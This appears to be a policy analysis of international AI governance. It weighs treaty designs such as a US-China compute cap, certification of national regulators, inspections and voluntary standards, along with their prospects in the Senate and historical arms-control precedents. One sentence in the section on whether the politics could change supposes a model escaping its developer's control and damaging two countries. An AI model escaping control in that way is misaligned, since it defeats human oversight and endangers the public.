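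Kokotajlo thinks the checking is feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Hidden sites are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, relies on a single analysis for the claim that outsiders could detect a secret site holding the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, and nobody has established how much smaller a site they could find. A site with that many chips could finish the Texas company's run in about four months. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the declared ones. His argument works while the declared projects are still advancing, but is much weaker once both countries have paused.

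Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Like many sovereigntists, they expect Americans to comply while China cheats, and they think any slowdown helps China because it is behind. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing email. The inspection argument is strong against rules on how countries use AI, but weaker against a cap on training, which takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The argument that the leading country has more to lose from a slowdown is harder to answer and would probably persuade more senators.

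The AI companies are split. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A verified US-China cap nearly meets those requirements. But Plan A would also make companies publish how they train their models, and most would fight hard to keep that secret.

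### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The idea came partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries then decide whether to let that country's planes land. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls below the international standards.

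In one version of the proposal, each certified country would license three things at home:

- the development and release of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that train them
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Under this design, a company would need a licence for runs starting at 10²⁴ operations, the same threshold at which the institute's draft begins its ban. An American regulator would decide whether to license the Texas company, and an American court could review the decision. If the regulator approved the run, the international organisation couldn't stop it, but it could withdraw the United States' certificate if American regulators kept ignoring the standards. Other members would then refuse imports that relied on American AI, and could stop selling the country specialised hardware.

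The threat of trade penalties would work well against a small country and poorly against the United States. A European government that cut off American AI would deprive its own businesses of most of the best models. Taiwan and the Netherlands have more leverage, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, but both rely on American military protection. Trager and colleagues would require every member to write the trade penalties into its own law, so that enforcement happens by default. They acknowledge that if a few key markets left, their departure could lead others to follow.

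According to the proposal, the organisation wouldn't need a treaty to give it special powers. A president might therefore be able to join without 67 Senate votes, though Congress would still have to pass the licensing law. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) develops the idea of certification further, proposing to extend to AI the accreditation networks through which countries already recognise one another's certificates. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cautions that AI governance can't simply copy the aviation and shipping bodies. One obvious difference is that an airport can turn away an unsafe plane, but border checks can't stop someone from downloading an unsafe model.

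### Inspections with security exceptions

Governments could also copy the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names as possible models for an AI verification body. Each country would declare its large data centres and training runs, and international inspectors would check the declarations. The treaty would set no shared cap, and either government could exclude a site for national security reasons. The Texas company could start its run unless an American law forbade it. If the company went ahead, the inspectors would record the run and China would learn of it.

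The exception would make senators much more likely to support the treaty, but it could exempt the projects that matter most. Commercial and military AI are already hard to separate. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

### Standards without binding powers

In the mildest design, a US-led body publishes tests and safety standards, and allied countries adopt the ones they choose. Nobody can refuse the Texas company permission to train its next model, even if its last one failed a test.

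Congress could give companies a reason to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models. A developer that failed certification would lose this protection but could still train models. Ball's plan covers only the United States, but allies could agree to recognise the certificates.

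Governments sometimes refuse to sign even non-binding texts. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Standards written by the United States would be more popular in Washington, but China would have little reason to follow them.

### How the designs compare

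The entries in this table are judgements, and they refer to the Senate that takes office in January 2027.

| Design | Senate support | New statute? | Constitutional exposure | Industry position | Ease of US exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global agency with a veto | Far below 67 | Yes | High | Strong opposition | Hard, if leaving means giving up chips |
| US-China cap with joint verification | Below 67 now, possible if a Republican president leads | Yes | Fairly low | Divided | Legally easy, strategically risky |
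| Certified national regulators | 67 doubtful, but a statute may be enough | Yes, for licensing | Low | Divided, with large developers more favourable | Easy, with possible trade penalties |
| Inspections with security exceptions | 67 possible | Yes, for access to sites | Low | Worried about secrets | Easy |
| US-led standards body | 67 likely, or no vote needed | Only to add legal protection | Very low | Mostly favourable | Very easy |

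Senate support for the US-China cap is probably the most important entry. The treaty would need 11 Republican votes if every Democrat voted yes, and it offers Republicans a verified limit on China, which they want. With Trump opposed to slowing AI, it would fall well short. If he or a Republican successor had negotiated it, 11 votes would be within reach, since 13 Republicans voted for New START even though a Democrat had negotiated it.

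The design in the second row carries much less constitutional risk than the one in the first because an American official issues the refusal instead of a foreign one. Giving an American official that role would also remove one of the sovereigntists' best arguments, and it would greatly help a president who wanted strict limits.

Certification could pass as an ordinary law, which needs far fewer Republican votes than a treaty. It is the only design in the table that could subject frontier training to licensing by an American regulator without first winning 67 Senate votes or China's agreement. A later Congress could repeal the law just as easily.

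### What the milder designs give up

Suppose that in 2030 developers in the US and China are a year away from superintelligence, and each government fears that the other country will build it first. A US-China cap would stop developers in both countries, as long as it was low enough and neither country had a hidden site. A global agency would do somewhat better, because it could also stop developers elsewhere and could react to a dangerous new training method before the two governments had agreed what to do.

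Under certification, the standards body would publish some useful tests, but each national regulator would have to refuse to certify its own country's best company while its government worried about losing the AI race. Military projects would continue regardless. Each government would learn from inspections how far along the other was, which might calm both or make both speed up.

Most of the safety value comes from a shared cap that both sides can check, and a treaty can include one without giving foreigners a veto. A treaty without the cap is much easier to ratify but loses most of its power to stop a race.

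Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China can each reduce AI risks to protect their own security, whatever the other does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, since neither country's policy depended on the other's. This approach could help prevent accidents or stop terrorists from using a model, but it works badly when a country takes a risk mainly because its rival might take it first.

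### Ending or relaxing the limits

Senators will want to know how the country gets out of a cap, and China will want to know how hard that is. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes leaving early from relaxation conditions, which are agreed tests for raising the limit once AI is safe enough. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the main US-Soviet arms agreements, sets out tests for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends these terms:

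1. The limits last five years.
2. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
4. A country can withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. The institute's draft requires twelve months' notice.

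These terms would help the treaty pass the Senate. Senators would be voting for a temporary sacrifice, and the United States could veto any conditions for relaxing the limits. If the treaty allowed an extension, the president could probably agree to one without a second Senate vote, as Biden did with New START in 2021. But a treaty that took effect in 2030 would come up for renewal in 2035, under a president elected after it began. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the final years preparing to race.

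A pause may also get harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project can go faster as time passes. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six. Each side must therefore spend more on monitoring to catch a cheat in time, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still short of the five-year pause in Plan A, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so the finding that a pause gets harder to sustain is more reliable than the dates.

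Kokotajlo proposes making the growth reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the data centres they had built since it began. This would give each side more time to respond, but it is hard to imagine an American president doing it. If China had just been caught cheating, few voters would want their government to respond by demolishing American data centres, and the owners would have a strong claim for compensation.

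### Whether the politics could change

Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that it couldn't pass now, but they disagree about what could change that. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation.

A visible AI disaster might make a treaty easier to pass. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Senate approved it seven weeks later by 80 votes to 19. But the treaty didn't require foreign inspectors. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments took only five months to adopt conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims, but they didn't give any international body the power to close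 a reactor.

A crisis can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II arms treaty, which was already in trouble, and the vote never happened. The effect of an AI disaster would depend heavily on what happened. American and Chinese leaders would have a reason to talk if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged both countries. But if hackers used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, Congress would be more likely to demand faster American development. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that even an agreement negotiated after a crisis would face the problem that intrusive monitoring exposes secrets.

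**A president from the sceptical party** has the best record. Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences passed by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles passed almost as easily. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, has already urged Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi. But the Law of the Sea convention never reached the Senate floor, even though George W. Bush supported it in 2007. Opponents of a treaty also point to polarisation, and the defeat of the disability convention supports them. However, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment ten years later, which suggests that polarisation is not an absolute barrier. A Republican president would probably be necessary for an AI cap, but not sufficient.

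**Reciprocal limits on China** would remove the objection that united the Senate against Kyoto. Sceptics reply that China can't be trusted to comply, and they have a good precedent in the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept making biological weapons. That convention had no inspectors, so the precedent is mostly an argument for strong verification. Even then, senators who doubted the inspectors could conclude that the treaty would constrain only the United States in practice.

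The argument about speed is harder for supporters to answer. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they lose track of the chips, or if better methods make limits on training computation less effective. The treaties that Kelley and Pevehouse studied took an average of nearly four years after signature to get through the Senate. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, training a given model would take about 1/65 as much computation by the end of that time as on the day of signing. If both countries paused on the day they signed, Gan's 19 months would run out before the Senate approved a treaty that took the average time.

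The Senate can approve treaties quickly when it wants to, as it did with the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and with New START, which it approved within nine months of signing. Building the verification system for an AI treaty is likely to take longer than the vote. American chemical plants hosted their first inspections three years after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, and earlier arms control regimes took decades to develop, according to Anthropic's June report.

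Governments could do some of this work before they have the votes. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures now. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers depend so much on American progress. The United States followed the same order with the Kigali Amendment, setting domestic limits first. If an American licensing law and tested inspection equipment existed before the next crisis, a president could ask the Senate to extend rules that American companies already followed, which would be a much smaller request than creating new ones.
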